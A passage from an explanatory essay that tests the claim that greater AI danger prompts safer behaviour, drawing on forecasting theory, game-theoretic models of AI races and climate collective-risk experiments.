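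In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, tells the story of a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, whereas predictions about Halley's comet, for example, do not affect its orbit.

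In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes people's behaviour. Pichai's argument depends on this kind of self-defeating prophecy. Merton had discussed it in a 1936 essay, using the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. The prediction encouraged workers to organise, and their unions slowed the process Marx had described.

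Merton also describes two nations that each believe war is inevitable and answer every "offensive" move with a "defensive" one, until their stockpiles help cause the war. A warning about AI could have either effect. A government that hears AI will soon be dangerous might restrict it or might hurry to build it before a rival does, and a high p(doom) doesn't determine which it will do.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are also probabilities, so a single outcome can't show whether they were right. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) defines reflexive predictions by how they change the probability of the event. By that definition, a warning that cuts the chance of disaster from 40% to 20% is self-defeating, even if the disaster then happens.

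### A forecast that stays correct

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025).

Two papers answered him in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered forecasts of market prices, and Herbert Simon considered election polls, which might win votes for the leader or for the underdog. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their shared reasoning. If P is the published forecast, the outcome p depends on it:

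p = R(P),

where R describes how people react. A forecast is correct if R(P) = P, so that what happens after people have reacted is what the forecaster said would happen. Using a theorem from topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the authors showed that at least one such forecast exists if R is continuous and the quantities involved have upper and lower limits. Continuous means that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

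For a single probability, a graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the forecast, the vertical axis is the resulting risk, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Risk can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the curve showing the resulting risk for each forecast starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

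There is therefore no contradiction in publishing an estimate of AI risk that people will act on. But the proof doesn't establish what the risk will be where the curve meets the diagonal. It could be 1% or 60%.

Finding the correct forecast is also much harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that a forecaster can correct for a policymaker's whole reaction if they know exactly what it will be. But nobody knows anything like that precisely how the American and Chinese governments would react to a p(doom) of 30% rather than 10%.

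Even the existence proof has limits. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Which risk people react to

The distinction between underlying and residual risk matters a great deal here. Call the underlying risk u and the share of it that society removes r. The residual risk is then

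p = u × (1 − r).

Suppose u is 40% and society removes a share of the danger equal to twice the risk people perceive, up to 100%. These numbers are invented to show how the feedback works.

If people react to the underlying risk, they perceive a 40% risk and remove 80% of it, which leaves a risk of 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%.

If they react to the residual risk instead, their own efforts reassure them. The more danger they remove, the less they perceive and the less they are willing to do. The risk settles where the two balance:

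p = 0.4 × (1 − 2p)

1.8p = 0.4

p = 0.22, or about 22%.

At that point people perceive a risk of 22% and remove 44% of the danger, which leaves a risk of 22%. This makes 22% the only correct forecast in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. That chance of catastrophe remains even though the feedback is working.

With the same rule, other levels of underlying risk lead to these results:

| Underlying risk | Residual risk if people react to underlying risk | Residual risk if people react to residual risk |
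|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| 40% | 8% | 22.2% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |

Pichai found it ironic that a high risk could be a reason for optimism. In the middle column, an underlying risk of 50% is safer than one of 10% because it frightens people into removing the risk entirely. The most dangerous level is in between, at 25%.

The right-hand column has no such reversal, and changing the numbers would not produce one. As long as people do more when they perceive more residual risk, and less when they perceive less, the feedback can soften an increase in danger but can't turn it into a decrease. If the residual risk fell while the underlying risk rose, people would be less alarmed and would do no more than before, and without more effort the residual risk could not have fallen.

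A forecast could still keep the risk low if people reacted to it very strongly. To bring the risk from 40% down to 1%, society would have to remove 97.5% of the danger while perceiving a risk of only 1%. In the example, the percentage of the danger that society removes is twice the perceived risk. Here it would have to be 97.5 times the perceived risk, a reaction almost 50 times as strong. People would need to be willing to give up nearly everything that makes AI dangerous, including some of what makes it profitable, while the best forecasters were telling them they had a 99% chance of being fine.

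### When nobody acts below a threshold

Governments often act in steps, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that each small increase in perceived risk produces a little more action. A ban is either in force or not, and a minister may ignore a 15% risk but call an emergency meeting at 25%.

Suppose that nobody acts if the published forecast is below 20%, and that a forecast of 20% or more leads people to remove 90% of the danger. The underlying risk is still 40%. Publishing a forecast of 40% therefore cuts the risk to 4%, which makes the forecast look ten times too high. If the forecaster corrects it to 4%, nobody acts and the risk goes back to 40%.

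No other forecast would be accurate either. Every forecast below 20% leads to a risk of 40%, and every forecast of 20% or more leads to a risk of 4%. On the graph, the curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it. Grunberg and Modigliani's proof doesn't apply, because the reaction is no longer continuous.

Perdomo describes schools where counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed line, so reactions of this kind are not just a mathematical curiosity. He proves that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing between forecasts at random. In the AI example, the forecaster would publish a figure just under 20% four times in nine and 20% five times in nine. The resulting risk would average

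(4/9 × 40%) + (5/9 × 4%) = 20%,

which matches what the forecaster published. But this accuracy is worth very little. Four times in nine, the public would face a 40% risk that a slightly higher number would have cut to 4%.

Perdomo also warns that such forecasts are "not always desirable", though he judges them by how well they predict, not by how much harm they allow. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if the forecast is above 50%. A forecaster who switches between 50% and a number just above it is right on average, but predicts the outcome little better than a coin toss would. Forecasting 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, so the forecaster would be nearly certain of the outcome.

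A forecaster who cares more about survival than accuracy would publish 40% every time. That is the correct risk if nobody acts. It looks false only to people who compare it with what happened after they acted, but they may believe the next warning less. If people in the first example discount the next 40% forecast to 20%, they will remove 40% of the danger and leave a risk of 24% instead of 8%.

A whole society's response need not have such a sharp threshold. One government might act at 5% risk, another at 20% and a third at 60%, so their combined response would grow more gradually as the risk rose. But if a few governments and companies control most of the response, a single threshold can still decide the outcome.

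### Delay and failures that nobody can undo

The 22% figure assumes that people adjust at once. If they instead react in each period to the previous period's residual risk, the risk swings up and down at first. It starts at 40% with no safeguards, which alarms people into removing 80% of the danger, so the risk drops to 8%. They then relax and remove only 16%, and the risk climbs to 34%. It next falls to 13% and rises to 30%, and the swings slowly shrink until it settles at 22%.

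A higher underlying risk makes the swings worse. If the underlying risk is 50%, people who see the full danger remove all of it, then see no danger and remove none, so the risk alternates between 0% and 50% forever. If the underlying risk were smaller, the same society would settle down.

Economists know this pattern from the "cobweb" model, in which farmers decide how much to plant before they know what their crop will sell for. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension of Grunberg and Modigliani's work that used this model. Prices swung less and less until they reached equilibrium if the public forecast was perfect and the market was stable enough, but they never reached it if the forecast was imperfect.

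A farmer who plants too much wheat loses money and can plant less next year. A thermostat that lets a room get too cold for an hour does little harm if the average temperature is right. But people can't correct a mistake that causes their extinction, so average performance is the wrong measure of success.

Suppose that AI poses a 20% risk of extinction in its first dangerous year, and that people halve the risk every year after that. The yearly risk is then 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on towards zero. Anyone who plotted these figures would conclude that the feedback was working superbly. But the chance of surviving all of those years is

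0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … = 0.65,

or about 65%. If people took two years over each halving instead of one, the world would spend twice as long at every level of risk, and the chance of survival would fall to about 42%. In both cases people respond every time and never make the situation worse.

Forecasters also can't learn the right number by trial and error. Perdomo's method is to publish forecasts, observe what happens and adjust. With a hundred times as many trials, the error falls about tenfold. This is practical for a school predicting which students will struggle. Forecasters can practise on smaller AI accidents, but they can't test a p(doom) this way because human extinction can't be repeated.

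### Whether reassurance removes the alarm

The feedback model also shows how Pichai's optimism could prove wrong because people believe it. Suppose an expert whom everyone trusts correctly works out that people who face a 40% danger will remove 80% of it, and so announces that the risk of catastrophe is only 8%. The expert has not accounted for how people will react to the forecast. If they respond to the 8% figure instead of the 40% danger, they remove only 16% of the danger and leave a risk of almost 34%.

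Pichai's claim has the same structure. He is optimistic because he expects people to be alarmed, but if everyone shared his optimism, they might not be alarmed. His argument would then be most reliable when few people believed it. This effect is separate from a developer's own incentive to take less care, because it could also weaken the response of the voters and officials who are supposed to correct the problem.

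How much harm reassurance does depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes two types of people who cooperate only under certain conditions. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and contribute only when they think a common good is in danger. His example is traffic jams, because drivers who expect a road to be crowded avoid it and leave it clear. "Trackers" do whatever they expect others to do, as everyone does in a bank run.

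If Pichai tells hermits that humanity is about to unite against the danger, they will leave the work to others and prove him wrong, but trackers will join in. For example, a government that would restrict its own AI companies only if other governments did the same has more reason to act if it expects them to. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public prediction can come true even if no private prediction could have been correct. In such a world, whether people cooperate could depend on whether they expect others to. But the forecaster would need enormous credibility, and Pichai can't speak for governments or his competitors.

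Pichai has a better reply: people can react to the underlying risk. Someone in a burning building leaves because staying would be deadly. They may be almost certain of getting out alive because the exit is close, but they know they are safe only because they are leaving. Similarly, a government could believe that AI will probably turn out well and still pass strict laws, because it understands that the good outcome depends on them. This is the 8% case in the model, and it involves no contradiction.

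The comparison works because each person has to get out of the building themselves. AI safety is more like calling the fire brigade, which one person can do for everyone, so onlookers may each leave the call to somebody else, as in the smoke-filled room. To behave like the person inside the building, they would have to react to the underlying risk and also believe that their own call was needed.

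People also find it harder to keep reacting to a risk they can no longer see. A town can do it by paying its fire brigade through years without a serious fire. But once safeguards work, people can observe only the residual risk, and voters may decide that the danger was never real, a mistake known as the preparedness paradox. In the example, if a society slipped from reacting to the underlying risk to reacting to the residual risk, its danger would rise from 8% to 22%, without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

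Forecasters could make this mistake less likely by publishing two numbers, such as a 40% risk if governments and companies do nothing new and an 8% risk if they adopt a particular set of measures. People would then see that the danger is serious and that acting would reduce it. Pichai made both points without numbers, but a listener who remembers only his optimism will have forgotten the warning that was supposed to justify it.

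## Does a larger shared danger stop a race?

Even developers who see the risk clearly may not reduce it, because each has to consider what its competitors will do. Pichai expects a danger to everyone to override that competition. Researchers who have modelled AI races disagree about whether it would.

### Two firms and one catastrophe

Suppose two firms can either race to build a powerful AI or hold back. Winning alone is worth 10 and losing is worth nothing. If both race or both hold back, they tie, which is worth 5 to each. A catastrophe would reduce each firm's payoff by D, whichever firm caused it. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if neither firm races, 18% if one does and 20% if both do.

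A firm's expected payoff is its winnings minus the chance of catastrophe times D:

| Cost of a catastrophe (D) | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8.2 | −1.8 | 3 |
| 100 | 5 | −8 | −18 | −15 |
| 300 | 5 | −44 | −54 | −55 |

When D is 10, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

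When D is 100, a firm does best by doing what its rival does. If the rival holds back, the firm gets 5 by holding back and −8 by racing. If the rival races, the firm gets −18 by holding back and −15 by racing. The outcomes where both hold back and where both race are therefore stable, because neither firm gains by changing course alone. When D is 300, a firm does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

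If a rival holds back, holding back is the best response once 10 − 0.18D is less than 5, which happens when D exceeds about 28. Racing remains the best response to a rival that races until D reaches 250. Between those values, a larger danger makes an agreement to hold back easier to keep, but it doesn't stop a race that has already begun.

These limits depend on how much danger each firm adds:

| Chance of catastrophe if one firm races | If both race | Restraint is stable when D is above | Racing is stable when D is below |
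|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 20% | 28 | 250 |
| 20% | 20% | 25 | No limit |
| 10% | 19% | 50 | 56 |

In the middle row, one racing firm is enough to create the full danger, so a firm whose rival is racing can't reduce the risk by holding back. It races however terrible the catastrophe would be. In the bottom row, each racing firm adds a separate 10% risk, so holding back removes almost half of the danger, and the race stops being stable soon after restraint becomes possible.

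### Why two models of the race disagree

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found that restraint can be stable if the shared danger is large enough. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries that can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers dangers such as misalignment, where the AI pursues aims its developers did not intend.

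A country that accelerates alone therefore gains

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, accelerating is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 before subtracting c. Once c is above 24, a country whose rival is holding back has no reason to accelerate. But if the rival is already accelerating, both countries will bear c anyway, so accelerating too is still worth 24. Abraham and colleagues conclude that shared danger can make cooperation possible, but that countries also need ways to verify each other's conduct and establish that they both recognise the danger.

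*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, works out how high p(doom) must be for restraint to hold. If a joint pause is worth zero, winning is worth W and doom costs D, racing alone is a bad bet once

p(doom) > W ÷ (W + D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a p(doom) of 10% is enough to stop a leader from racing. If doom is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough, and if it is only as bad as winning is good, it takes 50%. A reader pointed out that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning very highly. Two leaders with the same p(doom) could therefore make opposite choices.

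The post was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence would fail with AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as arguing that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that people who fear AGI think building it is the same as "firing" it. A country that held back from building AGI would have nothing to retaliate with.

A formal version of this pessimism appears in work by David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026, compares deploying AGI first with letting a rival do so. V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, S is the follower's share of the value, and I is what the leader spends to deploy it. The payoffs are

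leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It cancels out when a firm compares them, so leading is better whenever

V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π].

Suppose that π is 80%, V is 10, I is 2, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is worth 8 − 20 − 2 = −14, and following is worth −20. The firm deploys because −14 is the smaller loss. It would deploy for any V above 2.5, but it would expect to gain only if V were above 27.5.

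Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper end rises to 252.5 and the lower end stays at 2.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which firms deploy at an expected loss. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, so the harm from war doesn't cancel out of the comparison between attacking and waiting, and greater harm discourages an attack.

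Tan concludes that a warning shot would do little to slow the race. If it only convinces developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, it raises D, which doesn't affect their choice. He makes an exception for an accident severe enough to make governments change the payoffs.

These results are compatible because they start from different situations. Abraham and colleagues examine whether countries that are holding back would keep holding back, while Tan assumes that the rival is already racing. In the opening example with D at 100, an agreement would hold if the firms could reach one, but a race that had already started would continue.

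Tan's result also concerns the severity of a catastrophe rather than its probability. The probability doesn't fully cancel out, because a firm collects the prize only if its AI is safe. If the follower gets no share of the prize, leading stops being worthwhile when the probability of safety, π, falls below the deployment cost divided by the prize, I ÷ V. In the numerical example, that means a p(doom) above 80%. If deployment cost only a hundredth of the prize, p(doom) would have to exceed 99%. A high enough p(doom) would therefore end the race even in Tan's model, but most published estimates are far lower.

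### Which of Tan's assumptions are doubtful

It is reasonable to assume that the AI industry is in a race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that such competition overrides attempts at control. Within two years, each side went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands, despite international talks on governing such weapons. But a drone mainly threatens the enemy, so the war is weak evidence about a danger that both sides share.

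A race can also slow down after it has started, since developers repeatedly decide what to train and release. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose their pace in each round until AGI arrives. The countries might agree to hold back, each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, a cheat has a lot to lose, because the countries can expect an average of 19 rounds of ordinary returns from AI before AGI arrives, compared with only one if the chance is 50%.

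This complicates Pichai's argument, because the threat of retaliation works best while AGI still seems remote, when people are least likely to be alarmed.

Tan's assumption that second place is worth almost nothing is more doubtful. He expects the first AGI to give its owner economic and military dominance. Abraham and colleagues note that a follower might benefit from the leader's work, and that China may be focusing on using AI widely while the United States focuses on the most advanced models. In Tan's example, a firm rushes only if V is above 2.5. If the follower receives a quarter of the value, V must be above 5. If it receives 40%, V must be above 12.5, so a firm competing for a prize of 10 would wait.

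The race, however, depends on how much leaders think second place is worth. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being "permanently left behind", and that any arms control deal would therefore be extremely unstable if the race was close. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports part of this argument with a model of two states. When the states are nearly level, a race can be the only stable outcome even if both acknowledge that it will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other moving first even more. But above certain levels of risk in the model, a state's best response is to pause.

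If the leader's failure caused human extinction, the follower would certainly suffer too. A smaller accident would mainly hurt the firm responsible, which would face most of the lawsuits and most of the lost business. The prospect of those losses can therefore deter a firm that an extinction risk would not.

Tan also gives the AI the same chance of being safe whether a firm leads or follows. This may be the weakest part of his argument, because he assumes elsewhere that the chance improves with time spent on safety research. His formula is

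π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where τ is the research time and λ is the rate of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, which is an invented figure, the chance of catastrophe is about 37% after two years and 22% after three. Suppose that a firm's restraint makes its rival feel less hurried, and the rival deploys after three years instead of two. With the other values as before, leading after two years is worth about −32, and following a year later is worth about −22. Holding back is then the better choice, and a larger D makes it better still.

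The same reasoning applies if a second racer adds its own danger. In the discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author acknowledges that a misaligned AI might cause doom even if it came second. Pausing could then be the only stable outcome when risk is high.

Danger can also speed up a race if each firm thinks it is the most careful. Suppose a firm believes its own AI has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. It then expects that leading would cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Tan calls the value of this reduction the "saviour premium". It is worth 10 when the harm from a catastrophe, D, is 100, and 100 when D is 1,000, so a worse catastrophe gives the firm more reason to hurry. A warning shot would have the same effect. Two rivals can both reason this way, though at least one must be wrong about being safer. Tan's examples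 of this reasoning include Elon Musk, who founded xAI to counter competitors he considered misaligned.

### Making the winner pay or share

Tan proposes making leading less attractive by imposing a cost only on the leader. Before deploying AGI, a firm would have to put up money, either in an account that someone else controls or through a catastrophe bond. It would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This avoids Shavell's judgment-proof problem because the firm would already have handed over the money.

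Tan calculates that the deposit should be 2D if the firm loses it only when its AI fails. The firm would then take its rival's losses into account as well as its own. He concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin.

But stopping a particular firm may take much less. In Tan's example with a prize of 10, a deposit above 30 is enough to make the firm wait, because the deposit has to outweigh only the prize. If the firm were certain to lose its deposit by deploying without a certificate, a deposit above 6 would be enough.

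The larger the prize, the larger the deposit must be, and Tan accepts that a firm might gladly forfeit its money for strategic dominance. The United States and China also have no authority above them that could hold deposits from both. The remedy therefore suits companies under one government better than rival states.

Sharing the prize reduces the fear of losing. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement that whoever succeeds with AGI will share part of the gains. If the winner in the opening example must give the loser 3 of its 10, restraint becomes stable when D is above 11 instead of 28, and racing stops being the best response to a rival who races when D reaches 100 instead of 250. If one racer alone brings the full danger, sharing 3 reduces the advantage of joining the race from 5 to 2, and only an equal split would remove it.

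Prize-sharing works only if the loser trusts the winner to pay. If AGI let the winner dominate everyone else, nobody could enforce the agreement. A share of the profits also wouldn't reassure a government that feared military defeat. Prize-sharing is most credible when the winner remains subject to law, but in that case coming second is probably less bad than Tan assumes.

### When knowing about rivals makes things worse

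Certificates and agreements require inspections, which might also reveal how far along each developer is. Tan expects this knowledge to calm a leader whose rival is years behind. But if a lagging developer learns that its rival is about to succeed, it may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as an article in 2016) found a more general problem with information. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability, between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the team's level of safety, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. The model also gives teams a level of enmity, which measures how much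 they mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who succeeds.

For two teams and a maximum capability of 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% |

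In both columns, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting precautions. If every team's capability is public, the leader can be careful and still win only if it is far enough ahead, so a close race is dangerous. Adding a third team would also raise the risk, from 25% to 50% when enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's capability.

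This is consistent with the advice to verify what rivals are doing, because Armstrong and colleagues modelled knowledge of developers' capabilities, while an agreement depends on knowing whether they comply. Inspectors could confirm that each developer was keeping to the agreed safeguards without telling its rivals how close it was to success.

Their model also gives Pichai some support. Enmity measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so a worse disaster lowers it. If a team values its own success at 10, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −D, its enmity is

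10 ÷ (10 + D).

Raising D from 0 to 10 therefore moves the teams from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one, where the risk is lower whatever they know. The shared harm doesn't cancel out here because the winner's precautions determine how likely a disaster is, so a team that cuts precautions to win increases the danger to itself.

### Whether danger makes people impatient

A larger danger could also weaken prevention even when there is no rival. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who expect extinction care less about the future, so they have less reason to invest in preventing extinction.

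People value future benefits less partly because they may not live to enjoy them. Their own deaths matter less if they care about their children, who can enjoy those benefits instead, but extinction would leave no children to do so. In one version of the model, the population is constant and people value their descendants' welfare as much as their own. They then multiply a benefit t years away by

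(1 − M)^t,

where M is the chance of extinction each year. At an M of 0.1%, a benefit 20 years away keeps about 98% of its value. At 5%, it keeps only 36%, so a safety programme that takes 20 years to pay off looks much less attractive. What counts is the risk people believe in, even if they are wrong, so a successful warning about AI could itself make them less patient.

But Growiec and Prettner allow an exception that covers much of what Pichai has in mind. If people believe a measure will reduce the risk of extinction, they can support it and expect a longer future as a result. Someone convinced that AI is dangerous might therefore lose interest in a new railway but still support a pause in AI development.

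How much they would value that pause depends on how long they expect the danger to last. If humanity faces a 4% risk of extinction every year forever, it can expect to survive for about 25 years, and halving the risk adds another 25. If the yearly risk is 1%, halving it adds 100 years, so prevention is worth less when the danger is greater. But if the danger lasts for only one year, after which humanity can expect another 1,000, halving a 4% risk adds 20 years on average, and halving a 1% risk adds only 5. The paradox is therefore a problem for Pichai mainly if people think AI will remain dangerous whatever they do.

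In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the same two economists calculate that a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a very small risk of extinction, though an impatient planner would give up less. Like the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, this planner has no competitors. Tan's cancellation result doesn't depend on patience, so a firm that cared deeply about the distant future might still race.

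### How danger can make up for distrust

Tan's firm is certain that its rival will race, but real developers are usually unsure. Suppose that one racer alone brings the full 20% danger, as in the version of the opening example where the cost cancels out. Let q be the chance that the rival will hold back. If the rival does, the firm gains 0.2D − 5 by holding back too. If the rival races, the firm loses 5 by holding back. Restraint is therefore the better choice when

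q × (0.2D − 5) > (1 − q) × 5,

which simplifies to q > 25 ÷ D.

If D is 30, the firm needs to be at least 83% confident its rival will hold back. If D is 100, it needs 25% confidence, and if D is 1,000, only 2.5%. A larger danger can therefore make up for a good deal of distrust, even in the case that seemed worst for Pichai's argument. The harm from a catastrophe becomes irrelevant only when the firm is sure its rival will race regardless.

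Developers who say a race is inevitable may help make it so by convincing their competitors that restraint is hopeless. A government could instead encourage restraint by letting inspectors confirm that its companies have slowed down.

Pichai's claim is most plausible when competitors can check what the others are doing and doubt that they are determined to race. It is also more plausible if each competitor would add to the danger by racing and could accept coming second. The claim fails when rivals are nearly level, expect the winner to take everything and believe that their own restraint would change nothing. If each of them also thinks AI would be safest in its own hands, a greater fear of catastrophe will make them race faster.

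## Do people cooperate more when the danger is greater?

The race models assume that everyone calculates their own interests correctly. Since 2008, researchers have tested how people actually behave by giving them money and threatening to take it away unless their group cooperates. These experiments are about climate change rather than AI, but they come close to testing Pichai's claim directly, because the researchers can raise the danger and see whether people cooperate more.

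### A game with three levels of danger

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the original game. Players in groups of six each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, they chose whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account, and the group had to collect €120 by the end. A fair share was therefore €20, half of each player's starting money.

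If the group reached the target, players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the money in the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group fell short, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the group. The players knew their group's chance.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Groups that reached the target | What a player can expect to keep if nobody pays |
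|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

More groups succeeded when the danger was greater, as Pichai would predict. But groups facing a 10% danger had good reason not to pay (see the last column). Paying a fair share left a player with €20, while players in a group that paid nothing would keep €36 each on average. At 50% the two choices were worth the same. Paying was clearly the better choice only at 90%, and half of the groups still failed there.

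Those five groups narrowly missed the target. Their members knew the danger, believed it and paid most of what was needed, then faced a 90% chance of losing the rest of their money. The first two of Pichai's four premises held and people made a serious effort at the third, but the joint effort was slightly too small to work.

The game also shows that the price of safety matters as much as the danger. Players who care only about their average winnings should give up half of their money to remove a risk only if it is above 50%, but they should give up a tenth of it to remove any risk above 10%. Cheaper safety measures could therefore make AI developers more willing to cooperate even if the danger stayed the same.

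With only ten groups at each level, the numbers are rough. If the danger made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as wide as five successes to one about one time in seven. In a later experiment at the 50% level, five of ten groups succeeded, as many as in the original experiment at 90%.

### Promises and unequal shares

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes that later experiment, which studied 240 students. A computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds, so each group already had €36 in the account when its players began making their own choices. This head start may explain why these groups did better. A player who paid a fair share from then on would end with €20, compared with an expected €17 if nobody paid any more.

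In some groups, the computer first took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. When the players began choosing their own payments, the first three had €28 each and the others had €40, much as some countries grew rich by emitting carbon while others did not. Players in some groups could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they planned to pay.

| | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
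|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The danger was 50% in every group, yet the success rate ranged from two groups in ten to seven in ten. Fair shares and a chance to talk seem to have mattered about as much as the level of danger did in the original game, though these samples are just as small.

In the unequal groups that succeeded, the richer players made up for what the computer had taken from the poorer ones. In those that failed, richer players paid €12.83 on average over the whole game and poorer players €18.17. When Tavoni and colleagues asked afterwards whether the rich should have paid more, 90% of the poorer players and 62% of the richer ones agreed.

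Other experiments found that the poor pay more than their share. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% game and added groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Poorer players contributed more than richer ones, sometimes twice as much. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that the poor could still contribute disproportionately when players agreed on what was fair.

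The companies and countries leading in AI resemble the richer players because they have the most to give up by slowing down. The games suggest that it helps when richer players act first. In the first round where players could choose how much to pay, richer players in successful groups paid €3.17 of a possible €4, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. But a rich player who paid early did not risk falling behind a competitor, as a leading AI developer might by slowing down first.

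The small number of frontier developers may also help. In *Risk of collective failure*, Santos and Pacheco (2011) used a mathematical model and found that high risk makes cooperation much more likely when groups are small and the requirements for success are strict. They argue that agreements within small groups work better than a single agreement that tries to include almost everyone. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested groups of three, seven and eleven and found that even very simple messages between players improved the results. With messages, fewer players were free riders, who leave most of the contributing to others, but the remaining free riders did not contribute more as the game went on.

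### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in the games described so far knew exactly how much their group had to pay. Nobody knows how much it would take to avoid a catastrophe from AI. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2012), the economist Scott Barrett worked out that a treaty can easily coordinate countries if they know the threshold for catastrophe and would gain a lot by avoiding it. It makes no difference if they are unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. But if they are unsure where the threshold lies, coordination typically collapses.

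Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this on 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, every member lost €15.

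Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only the range it would fall in, and a computer drew the number after they had bought their chips.

| Threshold | Reduction in a player's expected loss from one more chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it is the last chip needed, otherwise nothing | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 |
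| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

In the second row, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the last row, the most successful group cut the probability of catastrophe by 7%.

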